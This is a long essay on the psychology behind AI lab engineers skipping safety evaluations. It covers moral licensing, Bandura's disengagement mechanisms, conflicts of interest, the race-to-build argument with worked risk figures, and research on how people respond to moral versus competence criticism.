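The evidence is very weak for moral licensing through private self-image, the version that would matter most here. A manager probably needn't worry that praising an engineer's safety work will make them skip the next evaluation. Licensing through reputation is more plausible, and engineers work in front of colleagues. If it happens in AI labs, it would most likely affect someone whom everyone already considers careful, because that person can release a model without its evaluation and expect the team to assume there was a good reason.

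*Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016) concludes that a good deed tends to lead to more good deeds (consistency) when people think about how it reflects their values, and to fewer (licensing) when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. If so, an engineer who thinks "I care about the people who use this" should put more effort into safety than one who thinks "I've already done two evaluations this month". The idea is sensible, but it came out of the same set of studies that has replicated badly.

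### Moral disengagement

With licensing, people feel good about themselves first and make less effort afterwards. With moral disengagement, they cut a corner, or are about to, and then find a way to excuse it. Albert Bandura, the psychologist who developed the idea, described eight ways of doing this. Here they are with invented statements from an engineer who has released a model without its misuse evaluation:

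- Moral justification, or presenting the act as serving a good cause: "Doctors are waiting for this model. Every week we delay costs lives."
- Euphemistic labelling, or giving the act a milder name: "We shipped with reduced eval coverage." (Nobody tested whether the model helps people make poisons.)
- Advantageous comparison, or setting the act beside something worse: "Most companies don't test for this at all."
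- Displacement of responsibility, or pointing to an authority: "The launch date came from the top. I just run the pipeline."
- Diffusion of responsibility, or spreading the blame over a group: "Forty people approved this release."
- Disregarding or distorting the consequences: "Show me one person who has actually been hurt by a chatbot answer."
- Dehumanisation, or thinking of the victims as less than human: "It's only 0.1% of traffic."
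- Attribution of blame, or blaming the victims: "If people believe everything a chatbot tells them, that's on them."

Of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement, dehumanisation fits least well. Bandura had in mind people who describe their victims as animals or savages, and an engineer who refers to users as "0.1% of traffic" doesn't despise them. But the engineer never meets those users, so ignoring them takes no effort. On a service with ten million requests a day, 0.1% is 10,000 requests.

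Several of these statements resemble what developers told interviewers about where their responsibility ends. Forty people may have approved the release, but if each assumed that someone else had read the results, the number of approvals is a reason for more concern. Engineers can test such a statement by asking whether they would accept it from a rival lab after an accident.

A good self-image could make disengagement more tempting, because the person has more to protect. However, Hertz and Krettenauer cite research that points somewhat the other way, in which a strong moral identity made these mechanisms less effective. The tendency to disengage seems fairly stable. Psychologists measure it by asking people how far they agree with general statements of this kind. Aarhus University's *Does "feeling right" make us act right?* describes three studies in which 3,150 people completed this sort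 of questionnaire and a measure of honesty and humility. The studies tested whether "feeling right" would change how people behaved on tasks about cheating and tax reporting. It didn't, and people's behaviour stayed in line with their measured character.

That result is about cheating for money, which most people recognise as wrong. The engineer's case is less clear, because skipping an evaluation may never feel like a moral choice.

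### Conflicts of interest that good people miss

A person who disengages has noticed a problem and explains it away. *Bounded Ethicality as a Psychological Barrier to Recognizing Conflicts of Interest* (Chugh, Bazerman and Banaji, 2005) deals with people who don't notice that anything is wrong. Ethical Systems' *Decision Making* describes bounded ethicality as the predictable ways in which people act unethically without being aware of it. These people fail to meet standards they sincerely hold, rather than changing the standards to suit themselves.

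Tenbrunsel's (2010) commentary *Bounded Ethicality and Conflicts of Interest* lists people's inflated views of their own morality, their competence and what they deserve among the processes that work against objective judgement.

Suppose an engineer owns shares in the lab, and the shares will rise if a model launches on time. The release plan says that the model must give "no meaningful help" with harmful requests. In testing, it gives partial answers to three of 200 such requests. The engineer rightly believes that they would not fake a safety result for money. But they still have to decide whether a partial answer is "meaningful", and this feels like a technical question with no connection to the shares. The more certain the engineer is of their own honesty, the less reason they see to ask a colleague without shares to decide instead.

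Auditors are a useful comparison because their job depends on independence. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) followed a series of financial scandals in which American auditing had failed to provide that independence. It proposes a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. An engineer who evaluates their own employer's model has a similar conflict, usually with fewer rules about it.

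People also judge themselves more gently than they judge others. Harvard Magazine's *Excerpt from "Blind Spot"* describes an experiment in which some participants divided something unfairly and others watched someone else do so. Those who had done it themselves found it less objectionable than the observers did. An engineer who would be appalled if a rival counted three partial answers as a pass may therefore do the same without feeling guilty.

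It is easy to accuse an individual of bounded ethicality, and a sincere denial proves nothing. Researchers could still test for it in groups by giving the same anonymous test results to engineers with and without a stake in the launch and counting how many in each group call them a pass. Until someone does this at an AI lab, any estimate of the size of the bias there is a guess.

### "If we don't build it, someone less careful will"

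This argument should be considered separately because it might be correct. Its resemblance to two of Bandura's mechanisms, moral justification and advantageous comparison, doesn't make it wrong.

Suppose that a careful lab has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it builds a very powerful model, and that its rival has a 10% chance. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the rival will build the model whatever happens. The careful lab can stay out or join the race. The total risk then depends on what joining does:

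| What happens | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| The careful lab stays out and the rival builds the model | 10% | 10% |
| The careful lab joins, has an even chance of winning, and only the winner builds | ½ × 5% + ½ × 10% | 7.5% |
| The same race, but the hurry raises the risks to 8% and 14% | ½ × 8% + ½ × 14% | 11% |
| Both labs build, with the original risks | 1 − (0.95 × 0.90) | 14.5% |

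If only the winner builds the model and racing changes nothing else, joining reduces the risk because any chance of beating the rival is an improvement. People usually have this case in mind.

A faster race can reverse the result. With a competitor close behind, both labs may test less. If the risks became 8% for the careful lab and 14% for the other, the world would be safer if the careful lab stayed out, unless it had more than a two-thirds chance of winning. If rushing raised the careful lab's own risk above 10%, which is the risk if it stays out, joining would make things worse even if it were certain to win.

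In the last row of the table, joining raises the total risk even if no one hurries. If both labs end up building powerful models, the careful lab adds its own risk to the rival's instead of replacing it. (The calculation treats the two disasters as independent.) Joining could still be worthwhile if it made the rival safer, for instance because the rival copied the careful lab's methods or because the careful lab persuaded governments to regulate both. But the rival's risk would have to fall by nearly half, from 10% to below about 5.3%, to make up for the risk from the extra lab.

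The argument also depends on the rival going ahead anyway. In the favourable case, with an even race and no hurry, joining reduces the risk only if the rival has more than a two-thirds chance of building the model. Many people in the labs regard the technology as inevitable, which amounts to putting this chance at 100%. If they are wrong, joining could create the danger they hope to manage.

So the argument is valid under some conditions, and whether those conditions hold is a factual question. An engineer who uses it to make a decision would want to know how much the lab's entry has sped up the rival, and would have some idea of what evidence would make them leave. Another engineer at the same lab might repeat the same sentence for reassurance, and can stop at "someone less careful will".

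The argument is also a poor excuse for skipping safety work. The careful lab's 5% comes from evaluations, reports and delayed releases, not from its name or mission statement. If engineers neglect this work because they think the lab is already careful, the figure rises towards the rival's 10%, and the lab loses the advantage that justified joining it. Anyone who believes the argument should be especially reluctant to skip an evaluation.

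If two labs each think they are the more careful one, putting their own risk at 5% and the other's at 10%, at least one is wrong, and both will feel justified in joining. Bounded ethicality gives some reason to expect this, since people who judge their own conduct leniently will probably underestimate their own lab's risk.

### Can a safety-minded employer act as a licence?

Some AI labs present themselves as the safer choice. An engineer at one might feel that accepting the job was their good deed, and then take less care in their daily work. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

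The nearest evidence is about moral credit that people get from someone else's actions. Donnelly and colleagues mention a study in which people gained a moral licence because a close friend had chosen a minority candidate. Other experiments have looked at such credentials, but Kuper and Bott left four of them out of their analysis because this isn't licensing in the traditional sense. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Moral Licensing or How Charity Can Help Ruin the World* (2018), Nishat Babu, a lecturer in organisational behaviour, has suggested that licensing can also arise from corporate responsibility.

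In the one clear case of licensing that Donnelly and colleagues replicated, people who had earned money through a platform with a social purpose reported less of their income for tax. This is relevant because a job at a safety-minded lab is also paid work for a good cause. But it is only one result out of 25, and cheating on tax is very different from neglecting a safety evaluation.

A good self-image could also increase safety effort. Labs with a reputation for safety probably attract people who care about it, and people with a strong moral identity behave slightly better on average. Donnelly and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that good deeds lead to consistency when they require a sacrifice and to licensing when they don't. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job to work on safer AI may therefore want to live up to their principles, whereas one who would have taken the same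 job anyway has made no such sacrifice.

Reputation may be a bigger risk than self-image. If moral licensing happens mainly when others are watching, a lab's good reputation could matter because outsiders ask fewer questions and colleagues assume someone else must have run the test. To find out, researchers could remind some engineers of their employer's safety record and others of something neutral, then count how many in each group finish a tedious evaluation when they think a colleague will see the result and when they think nobody will.

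## How people respond when their morality is criticised

Seeing yourself as a good person doesn't seem to make you much less careful, but it gives you something to defend when a colleague calls you careless. This is why people often warn that accusations backfire. They can mean that an accusation works less well than a different message would have, or that an engineer accused of skipping an evaluation becomes less likely to run it than if the reviewer had said nothing. The second claim is much stronger, and most of the experiments can't test it because everyone in them received some kind of criticism or feedback.

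### Criticism of morality and competence at work

*Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve* (Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers, 2021) offers the most direct comparison between criticising people's morality and criticising their competence. It opens with a 2007 Dutch television interview in which a journalist questioned the former head of the bank ABN AMRO about the 26 million euros he received during its takeover. He became defensive and kept pointing out that such payments were normal in finance. Rösler and colleagues suggest that he might have been less defensive if the journalist had criticised his competence as a banker instead. The example is odd, because receiving 26 million euros doesn't look like a sign of incompetence, but their two studies deal with more ordinary complaints.

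In the first study, 196 working people, most in the UK, recalled two occasions when someone at work other than their boss had criticised them. One critic belonged to a group they identified with, usually their own team or people in the same position. The other was an outsider, usually from a different team or department. Some participants recalled criticism of their competence, such as being called unskilled, and the rest recalled criticism of their morality, such as being called dishonest. Participants then rated how motivated they had felt to improve, and how far they had accepted the criticism, planned to change and actually changed.

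The second study, with 385 people, reversed the first study's design. Each person recalled one criticism of their competence and one of their morality, either both from members of their own group or both from outsiders. This was a more sensitive test of the difference between the two types of criticism because it compared each person's responses to both.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Competence criticised | Morality criticised | Reliable difference? |
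|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: motivation to improve | 3.36 | 2.91 | Yes |
| Study 1: acceptance and change | 3.70 | 3.47 | No |
| Study 2: motivation to improve | 3.15 | 2.60 | Yes |
| Study 2: acceptance and change | 3.42 | 2.86 | Yes |
| Study 2: negative view of the critic and criticism | 4.34 | 4.73 | Yes |

Competence criticism did slightly better than moral criticism. In the second study, the difference in acceptance and change had a partial eta squared of 0.05, meaning that the type of criticism accounted for about 5% of the variation that other factors in the analysis didn't explain. The difference was about 0.3 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person's rating of a competence criticism would be higher than another person's rating of a moral one about 58% of the time.

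Every average for motivation and change is also below 4, the middle of the scale. People didn't find criticism from colleagues very useful, whatever it was about.

### Where the difference comes from

For the second study, Rösler and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference passes through other things that people reported. They had 0.56 points of acceptance and change to explain:

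- Competence criticism came with 0.56 points more motivation to improve, and each point of motivation went with 0.60 points more change. Multiplying the two gives 0.34.
- It came with a view of the critic that was 0.39 points less negative, and each point of negativity went with 0.41 points less change. This gives another 0.16.
- It came with 0.21 points less guilt and shame, and each point of guilt and shame went with 0.16 points *more* change. This takes away 0.03.

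About 0.10 is left over, which is small enough to be chance. (The parts don't quite add up because of rounding.)

Moral criticism made people feel somewhat more guilt and shame, and people who felt more of these emotions reported more change. But this benefit was too small to make up for their lower motivation and their suspicion of the critic. General unpleasantness didn't explain the difference between the two types of criticism, because people reported similar levels of other negative emotions, such as feeling tense or upset, after both. Whether someone looks upset is therefore a poor guide to how well feedback has worked.

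The study combined guilt and shame in one measure, so it can't show which of them had the useful effect. The difference matters for the accusation frame, which mainly evokes shame.

The mediation analysis also can't show what caused what. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting, often long after the event. Someone who changed may remember feeling motivated, and may have forgiven the critic since. Being motivated to improve is also nearly the same as having accepted a criticism. Rösler and colleagues found some overlap between their measures of the two, although the mediation result held when they removed the overlapping questions.

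### What people were recalling

A bigger problem is that participants chose which events to recall, so the two types of criticism concerned different faults. In the second study, 69% of the competence criticisms were about the results of someone's work, while the moral criticisms were most often about honesty, followed by cooperation and work ethic. Someone who works too slowly can speed up, but someone wrongly accused of lying has nothing to change. Rösler and colleagues let people recall unfair criticism because they expected them to avoid or cover up their real failures. They checked that moral criticism hadn't felt more severe and that most criticism of both types concerned specific behaviour, but not whether people deserved it.

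The evidence that people change is also self-reported. People may be reluctant to admit they took advice from a critic they resent, or may exaggerate how much they changed if they like the critic.

Skipping an evaluation could be criticised as a failure of competence or of morality. In the first study, the competence criticisms included forgetting a task, and the moral ones included not following company guidelines. A reviewer could honestly describe Friday's release either way, and Rösler and colleagues recommend talking about competence in this situation. They don't claim that every moral failure can or should be treated as a question of competence.

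Their own example shows the difficulty. They suggest responding to someone who lies about having done a task by focusing on the undone task instead of the lie. This might get the task done, but in a lab the lie may be more dangerous than the undone task. An engineer who invents the results of a misuse evaluation makes all their later results suspect, and asking them to run the evaluation today doesn't fix that.

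The messages in the studies also differ somewhat from the accusation and the craft message about the missing baseline. Telling someone they are unskilled is harsher than explaining why a baseline matters, and complaining about one dishonest act is milder than saying "that tells me what sort of person you are". The gap between a full accusation and a well-written craft message could therefore be larger than 0.3 standard deviations, though this is a guess until someone tests those messages.

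### Why a moral failure feels harder to repair

Rösler and colleagues cite research showing that people give more weight to bad evidence when they judge someone's morality, and to good evidence when they judge someone's competence. An engineer who forgot a baseline can show competence by producing one, but an engineer whom colleagues consider dishonest can't prove otherwise with one honest report, because dishonest people also tell the truth most of the time.

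People seem to expect their image to be harder to repair after immoral behaviour than after incompetent behaviour. In a study by Pagliaro and colleagues, 299 students rated how much effort this repair would take if members of their own group had seen the behaviour. Immoral behaviour scored 5.64 out of 9 and incompetent behaviour 4.32.

Van der Lee, Ellemers and colleagues (2023) looked for physical signs of the same difficulty. *Threatened by the immoral, challenged by the incompetent* draws on a theory about how the body responds to a demanding task. When people feel able to cope, their heart pumps more blood and their blood vessels relax, which psychologists call a state of challenge. When the task seems too much for them, the heart pumps relatively little blood and the vessels tighten, which is called a state of threat.

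In the first experiment, students recalled a time when a group had judged them immoral or incompetent, then gave a short speech by webcam to a fictitious new group. In the second, students were told that another member of the new group had a history of being judged immoral or incompetent. Across the 86 students with usable recordings from both experiments, reminders of immorality moved people towards threat, while reminders of incompetence moved them towards challenge. The difference was 0.46 standard deviations, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect (0.03) to a large one (0.89), and neither experiment was convincing alone.

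In Van der Lee and colleagues' study, students reminded of immorality also had to speak about the role of morality in the coming task, while the others spoke about competence. Speaking to strangers about ethics just after remembering their own misconduct would make most people's blood vessels tighten, so the students' reaction may not show how people respond to criticism in general. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. Still, students who recalled an immoral act were more inclined to think that the new group would see their behaviour as fixed (4.68 out of 7, against 3.97), which fits the idea that a moral failure feels permanent.

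People seem to respond better to moral criticism when they have a chance to put things right. According to *Mastering moral misery* (2016), being judged immoral mainly made people feel guilty and less able to cope, but they felt more able to cope when they expected an opportunity to restore their image. Van der Toorn, Ellemers and Doosje (2015), in *The threat of moral transgression*, similarly found that people were less defensive about moral failures when they had an opportunity to act morally. "Please run it today" offers such an opportunity, so even the accusation about Friday's release might do less damage if it ends with that request than if it ends with a judgement of the engineer's character.

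*Mastering moral misery* also has a warning for anyone who thinks competence is the safe subject. Being judged incompetent mostly made people angry.

### Explaining instead of changing

Some of the evidence favours moral criticism over criticism of competence. Pagliaro and colleagues asked 156 students to each imagine overhearing close friends discuss two things the student had done: speeding except near speed cameras, and getting a job through improper connections. Some friends called this immoral and others called it stupid. Students whose friends called it immoral were much more willing to explain and justify themselves (7.42 out of 9, against 5.54 for those whose friends called it stupid). Students praised as moral or smart scored close to the lower figure.

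Moral criticism from friends makes people want to repair their reputation, but they can try to do that without changing their behaviour, as with the long post in the team channel. Similarly, a driver criticised for speeding can argue that speed limits are too low instead of slowing down.

The difference between this study and Rösler and colleagues' is therefore smaller than it looks. The same engineer could write the post, report little change, and strongly want to be seen as a decent person throughout. Pagliaro and colleagues think moral evaluation could improve compliance with company policies if it comes from insiders, but warn that it may provoke defensiveness. They cite earlier research in which a first sign of disrespect made people work harder for their group, while continued disrespect made them want to leave, so a lab that keeps accusing its more conscientious engineers might lose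 them.

### When the critic is an outsider

People are more likely to reject criticism of their group when it comes from an outsider than when a member makes the same point. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect. Ireland (2024) attributes it to people seeing the outsider's criticism as less constructive and less legitimate. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups* (2023) also traced the effect to these perceptions, and found that it didn't depend on how people felt about the other group.

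Rösler and colleagues extended this research to criticism of individuals. In their first study, people took a more negative view of outsiders who criticised them (4.82, against 3.90 for insiders) and reported less acceptance and change (3.24, against 3.93). In the second study, the difference in acceptance and change was smaller and could have been due to chance. Criticising competence rather than morality helped insiders and outsiders about equally, so an outsider who criticises competence should still expect a more negative response than a teammate who does the same.

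Most of the "outsiders" in these studies worked for the same employer as the person they criticised. In an AI lab, the outsider could easily be someone from the safety team. An engineer who trains models may see a safety reviewer as a member of another group with other priorities, even if both believe in the lab's mission.

Most research on the effect has measured opinions, not behaviour. In *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre ran five experiments to test whether people would give something up to defend their group. In the first, 118 University of Wyoming students read a comment complaining that Wyoming students lacked culture and diversity. Half believed another Wyoming student had written it, and half believed it was by someone at a rival university in Colorado. They had five minutes to write a reply and solve as many anagrams as possible, and could divide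 the time as they liked.

Students who thought the comment came from Colorado spent 129 seconds on their reply, compared with 90 seconds for those who thought it came from a fellow student, a difference of 13% of the time they had. They also solved fewer anagrams, 3.7 compared with 5.2. Both groups disagreed with the comment about equally, but 21% of those replying to the outsider criticised the person who wrote it, compared with 3% of those replying to a fellow student.

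The effect was weaker when the alternative to writing was more attractive. In the second experiment, German students answered a comment calling Europeans old-fashioned and arrogant, and could spend the rest of their time watching a funny cartoon. They still wrote longer when they thought the critic was American, but only by about 22 seconds out of six minutes. In the third experiment, the alternative was solving anagrams, each of which earned a ticket in a lottery for a $30 gift card, and the difference in writing time was too small to be reliable.

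The last two experiments tested a remedy. Before reading the comment, some students wrote about why a value such as work ethic was important to their university. In the fourth experiment, students who did this exercise no longer spent extra time on the outsider's comment. The fifth experiment did not clearly replicate this result, though the averages differed in the same direction. Even after the exercise, students still criticised outside commenters more.

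Taken together, the experiments show an effect of 0.36 standard deviations on time and 0.38 on anagrams. The criticised students spent more of their time arguing, but both groups solved anagrams at about the same speed, so the criticism doesn't seem to have impaired their thinking.

These results are relevant when a newspaper calls a lab reckless. Engineers who identify strongly with the lab might write rebuttals, which would take time from their other work. But the experiment invited students to reply, whereas most engineers can leave public replies to the press office. The comments were also about a whole group, and no single student could make Wyoming more diverse, but an engineer can do something about a missing evaluation. Nobody has shown that outside criticism makes engineers less likely to run evaluations.

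Wounded pride probably isn't the only cause either. FORRT's *Beyond motivated reasoning*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, describes a later experiment by Thürmer and McCrea with a larger sample and a plan registered in advance. It found the usual effect among members of the criticised group, and an even larger one among bystanders, who had no group of their own to defend. The bystanders may think it is rude for outsiders to criticise, in which case reassuring engineers about their goodness wouldn't solve the problem. Using expert critics may not solve it either, since Thürmer and colleagues cite studies in which people rejected even good arguments and experienced critics when the critics were outsiders.

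### Who becomes defensive

People differ in how they take bad news about themselves. Heine, Schmukle and Dufner (2025) studied this in *The Ego's Bodyguard*, a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before they collected the data. They gave 1,744 German-speaking adults a test of "social sensitivity" that involved reading people's expressions from their eyes. They then told each person, at random, that they had done better than either 80% or 20% of other people.

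People who got the bad result rated the test's validity 0.84 standard deviations lower than those who got the good result, and the researchers' competence 0.62 lower. They also thought social sensitivity mattered a little less (0.19). Some of this was a bad mood, since they also gave lower ratings to photographs of everyday objects such as a mug (0.25), but that can't account for the much larger difference in ratings of the test.

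People who already thought they were good at what the test measured reacted most strongly. Someone who rated their own social sensitivity one standard deviation above average judged the test about 0.4 standard deviations less valid after bad news, and about 0.2 more valid after good news. People who agreed strongly with statements such as "I am the most helpful person I know" showed a similar pattern. General self-esteem mattered much less.

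Heine and colleagues expected people who value self-knowledge to be less defensive, but found that they were more defensive. In the detailed figures, these people trusted a flattering test more than others did, but trusted an unflattering one no more than others did. An engineer who says "I always welcome feedback" may be sincere and still welcome good feedback more than bad feedback.

By analogy, engineers who take pride in being careful should be the most likely to dispute a charge of carelessness, because they have more to lose by admitting a mistake than engineers who have never claimed to be especially careful. But the feedback in this experiment was about social skill, not morality, so the analogy needs testing.

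Disputing the result also has an innocent explanation. Someone with years of evidence that they read people well can reasonably suspect a 20-question test that puts them in the bottom fifth. In this experiment the suspicion was correct, because the result was made up. An engineer with a long record of thorough work has a similar reason to question a reviewer who calls them careless. Disputing a charge is fully defensive only when the person does it instead of looking at the results page.

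### Resentment of people who do better

A colleague who acts on moral grounds can make people defensive without accusing anyone. In 2012 the psychologists Julia Minson and Benoît Monin named the habit of disparaging such people "do-gooder derogation". In their research, the more meat-eaters expected vegetarians to look down on them, the more negative they were about vegetarians, and thinking about this judgement beforehand made them harsher. In earlier experiments by Monin and other colleagues, people who had gone along with an objectionable task disliked someone who refused to do it on principle, while observers who hadn't done the task liked the person who refused.

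Suppose an engineer delays a model's release by a day to finish the misuse evaluation, a week after three colleagues released theirs without it. Even though the engineer has said nothing about them, the colleagues may feel criticised and start calling the engineer slow or self-righteous. A new employee who had no part in the earlier releases might admire the same behaviour.

People can also direct their resentment at another group. *A Cleansing Fire* (Rothschild and Keefer, 2017) describes research by Täuber and van Zomeren in which people became more outraged at another group after a threat to their own group's moral standing. Rösler and colleagues add that the other group in that research appeared morally superior. Telling engineers that a rival lab behaves more ethically may therefore make them angry at the rival and newly interested in its failings.

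These studies measured what people felt and said about others. People can dislike a vegetarian and still eat less meat, and an engineer can scoff at a careful colleague and still quietly copy the colleague's test script. The more immediate harm is probably to the careful engineer, who may decide that being thorough in public isn't worth it.

### Harassment training as a field test

The best evidence from real organisations concerns sexual harassment. *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) covers 805 private US employers from 1971 to 2002. By 2002, 82% trained managers about harassment and 64% trained other employees.

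Harassment training for managers usually teaches them to recognise signs of harassment, intervene, and help people use the complaints process, so it treats them as allies of the victims. Training for employees typically covers which acts the law forbids and what the punishments are. According to Dobbin and Kalev, this treats male employees as suspects.

Harassment is hard to count, partly because good training can increase complaints. Dobbin and Kalev therefore used an indirect measure, the share of management jobs held by women. Harassment often drives women to quit, so a programme that reduces it should leave more women to promote and keep as managers.

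Dobbin and Kalev used a fixed-effects design, which compares each employer with itself before and after it introduced a training programme. Comparing employers that had training with those that didn't would be misleading, because they differ in many other ways. In a fixed-effects design, anything about the employer that stays the same, such as its industry, drops out of the comparison. Dobbin and Kalev also adjusted for other personnel policies, the make-up of the local and industry workforce, and trends over time in each state and industry.

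After employers introduced training for managers, the shares of white, Black and Asian-American women in management rose. In workplaces that started with very few women managers, the share of white women rose by an estimated 16% in relative terms, for example from 5% of managers to about 5.8%. In workplaces where women already held more than 37.5% of management jobs, the shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women each rose by 14 to 16%.

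After employers introduced training for other employees, the share of white women in management fell, mainly in the workplaces with the most women managers. The shares of other groups of women did not reliably change overall.

This is closer than any of the experiments to showing that an accusation can be worse than silence, because the comparison is with having no programme. But other events that happened at the same time as the training could also explain the result, and fixed effects don't control for them. For example, if a company introduced employee training after a scandal, women might already have been leaving. The share of women in management can also change for reasons unrelated to harassment.

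The manager and employee training differed in audience and content as well as tone. Managers have the authority to step in and influence who gets promoted, and their training taught them what to do, while employees mostly learned what not to do. Friendly training might therefore achieve nothing with ordinary employees, because they have no power to intervene. Dobbin and Kalev also inferred the "allies" and "suspects" messages from typical courses and didn't measure how the trainees felt.

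Dobbin and Kalev think the decline happened because some men resist when women's progress threatens their dominance, not because of moral self-image. That would explain why the harm appeared where women had advanced furthest. Nobody's social position depends on skipping misuse evaluations in the same way, so this kind of backlash may not occur in AI labs. A closer parallel might be a team whose status in the lab depends on fast releases and which sees safety reviews as a way for another team to gain control.

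They also cite smaller experiments that are more worrying for accusers. The trainers most wanted to reach men who scored high on measures of how likely they were to harass someone, but these men often scored even higher after training about forbidden behaviour.

Dobbin and Kalev suggest training everyone to intervene when they see a problem. Such a course led more US Army trainees to report, four months later, that they had stepped in to stop sexual assault or stalking. For engineers, the equivalent would be practice in noticing when a colleague has skipped an evaluation and raising it, instead of an annual course on what happens to people who skip one.

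### How large a backlash to expect

The evidence suggests that ordinary engineers would respond somewhat less well to criticism of their morality than to criticism of their competence, but it doesn't support a general backlash. Suppose that 50 out of 100 engineers would run a missing evaluation after a message about competence. If behaviour followed the same pattern as Rösler and colleagues' ratings of acceptance and change, about 44 would run it after a message about morality, based on the first study, or about 39, based on the second. The real gap could be smaller, because participants were describing their own past, or larger if the message attacked the engineer's character. These results don't show that moral criticism would lead fewer engineers to run the evaluation than silence would, since even an accusation tells them that the results are missing.

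An engineer is most likely to react more strongly if they are proud of being careful, identify closely with their team and are accused by an outsider. The evidence for each factor comes from a different experiment, and no study has combined all three. When the critic is a close colleague, the engineer will probably care a great deal about the accusation, but may put their effort into explaining a past release instead of testing the model.

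The best evidence for strong backlash, in which people behave worse than if nobody had raised the subject, comes from men who were already inclined to harass and from workplaces where men may have felt that women's progress threatened their position. An engineer who skipped safety work only for lack of time does not closely resemble either group. A manager who is openly contemptuous of safety work might resemble them, and a lecture about character is unlikely to change that manager's mind.

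## When moral pressure works

Moral language at work seems to do better when people use it to ask for something, or to point out beforehand what is at stake, than when they use it to blame. Most of the evidence on moral criticism concerns blame for something a person has already done, so it isn't a good reason to avoid mentioning morality altogether.

### Moral arguments to managers

Many people avoid moral language at work even when their reasons are moral. In slides published by Ethical Systems (2016), the management researcher David Mayer calls this "moral muteness" and cites research that found it in managers and employees. An engineer who thinks a release could hurt people might therefore warn a manager only about lost sales.

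Mayer and colleagues tested whether economic arguments really are the better way to win managers' support for social issues, such as protecting the environment or curbing poverty. The American Psychological Association's press release, *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed* (2019), describes three surveys and an experiment:

- 141 working adults answered questions about times when they had raised a social issue with management. Almost half had done so.
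- 88 employees reported which arguments they had used, and their managers separately rated how persuasive they had been and whether the organisation had acted.
- In another 305 pairs, employees described how they had argued for an issue, and managers reported how much time and money they had put into it and whether they would have felt guilty about not helping.
- 170 adults imagined supervising an employee at a manufacturing company who suggested a green technology. They read business and moral arguments for it and rated how persuasive the employee was.

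In the surveys, moral language worked best when employees connected the issue with the organisation's own values or mission. Economic language was less effective. In the experiment, however, the economic argument worked better than the moral one. Mayer suggests that people imagining themselves as managers may have answered as they thought managers should, with profit in mind.

That is possible, but the experiment was also the only study in which the researchers chose the arguments. In real workplaces, employees probably speak more freely about morality to managers who already care about the issue, and those managers might have agreed anyway. Asking managers about the outcome stops employees from exaggerating their success, but it doesn't solve this problem. The surveys are therefore some evidence that moral arguments can work on managers, but much weaker evidence that they work better than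 economic ones.

The advice about values is more useful. Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* gives the example of a campaign for clean drinking water, which would appeal more to managers at a water utility than at a paper mill. In Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money*, Mayer warns that without such a link, moral language might backfire by drawing attention to how little the issue has to do with the company's main business.

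An engineer can easily connect a misuse evaluation with the mission of a lab that promises safe AI. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example had written to the manager two days before the release: "We tell people that we test our models for misuse. If this one goes out on Friday without the test, that won't be true." A manager who believes in the lab's mission can reply to this moral appeal that the model will help doctors, so the same values can also support releasing it on time.

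Mayer and colleagues also examined why moral language worked. They found evidence that managers expected to feel guilty if they refused, but not that they had a greater wish to do good. On this account, Wednesday's message works because the manager can still avoid the guilt by moving the release, which is no longer possible by Monday.

### When people think a task tests their morality

Psychologists have also tried telling people that a task will reveal how moral they are. In the first of these experiments, reported in *Moral concerns increase attention and response monitoring during IAT performance*, van Nunspeet, Ellemers and colleagues (2012) gave 66 non-Muslim students in the Netherlands a test of bias against Muslim women. The students used two keys to sort pictures as fast as they could. Pictures of women with headscarves shared a key with unpleasant scenes in one part of the test and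 with pleasant scenes in another. Students who took longer over the second pairing than the first got a higher bias score, and a score of zero meant they took equally long over both.

Half the students read that the test would show their values about treating people equally, and they averaged 0.13. The others read that it would show how well they could process new information, and they averaged 0.34. The gap is about half a standard deviation, but with so few students it only just reached statistical significance.

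"Performance" here means a bias score, which the students in the morality group reduced mainly by slowing down a little on the easier pairing. They made about as many mistakes as the others, so they seem to have been more careful rather than more skilful. Being careful for a few minutes is also much easier than spending a day on a tedious evaluation.

The effect depended on who was watching. In *Moral Impression Management* (van Nunspeet, Derks and colleagues, 2015), 94 students took the test while someone appeared to watch them by webcam and reacted to each answer with a thumbs up or down. The students believed that the observer had either their own personality type or a different one.

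| Average bias score | Told it tested morality | Told it tested competence |
|---|---|---|
| Observer from the student's own group | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Observer from the other group | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Mentioning morality made a large difference when the observer belonged to the student's own group, and almost none when the observer was an outsider. The researchers had invented these trivial groups that day. A team that has worked together for a year should matter more to its members, so an engineer might respond to a moral reminder from a teammate and ignore the same reminder from someone in another department.

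A second experiment with 64 students found no effect on bias. The researchers had cut the time for each answer from 680 to 550 milliseconds, and they think this left people no time to control their responses. They mention that the effect returned in a later experiment with the longer limit. If they are right, people need enough time to act on a moral motive, and an engineer who has an hour for a day's work may not finish it even if they care about it.

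*Social contexts and personal moral motives reduce implicit prejudice* (van Nunspeet, Ellemers and Derks, 2017) found that people showed less bias against those who wear headscarves when the observer wore one. When the observer didn't, emphasising morality reduced bias about as much. So a moral reminder may partly substitute for the presence of someone the behaviour could hurt. Inviting such a person to a lab's release meeting might do as much good as a speech about responsibility.

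Moral motivation may also have a drawback. In *Ironic Effects of Moral Motivation*, Stahl and Ellemers (2016) used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word, such as "red" printed in blue. People did better when they thought the task had implications for their morality rather than their competence. But in a second study, working on a morally important task left people with poorer mental control afterwards, and so less inclined to see things from someone else's point of view. This would make misuse testing harder, because engineers have to imagine what a malicious user would try. The finding needs to be replicated before teams change their testing schedules in response.

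### Promises made beforehand

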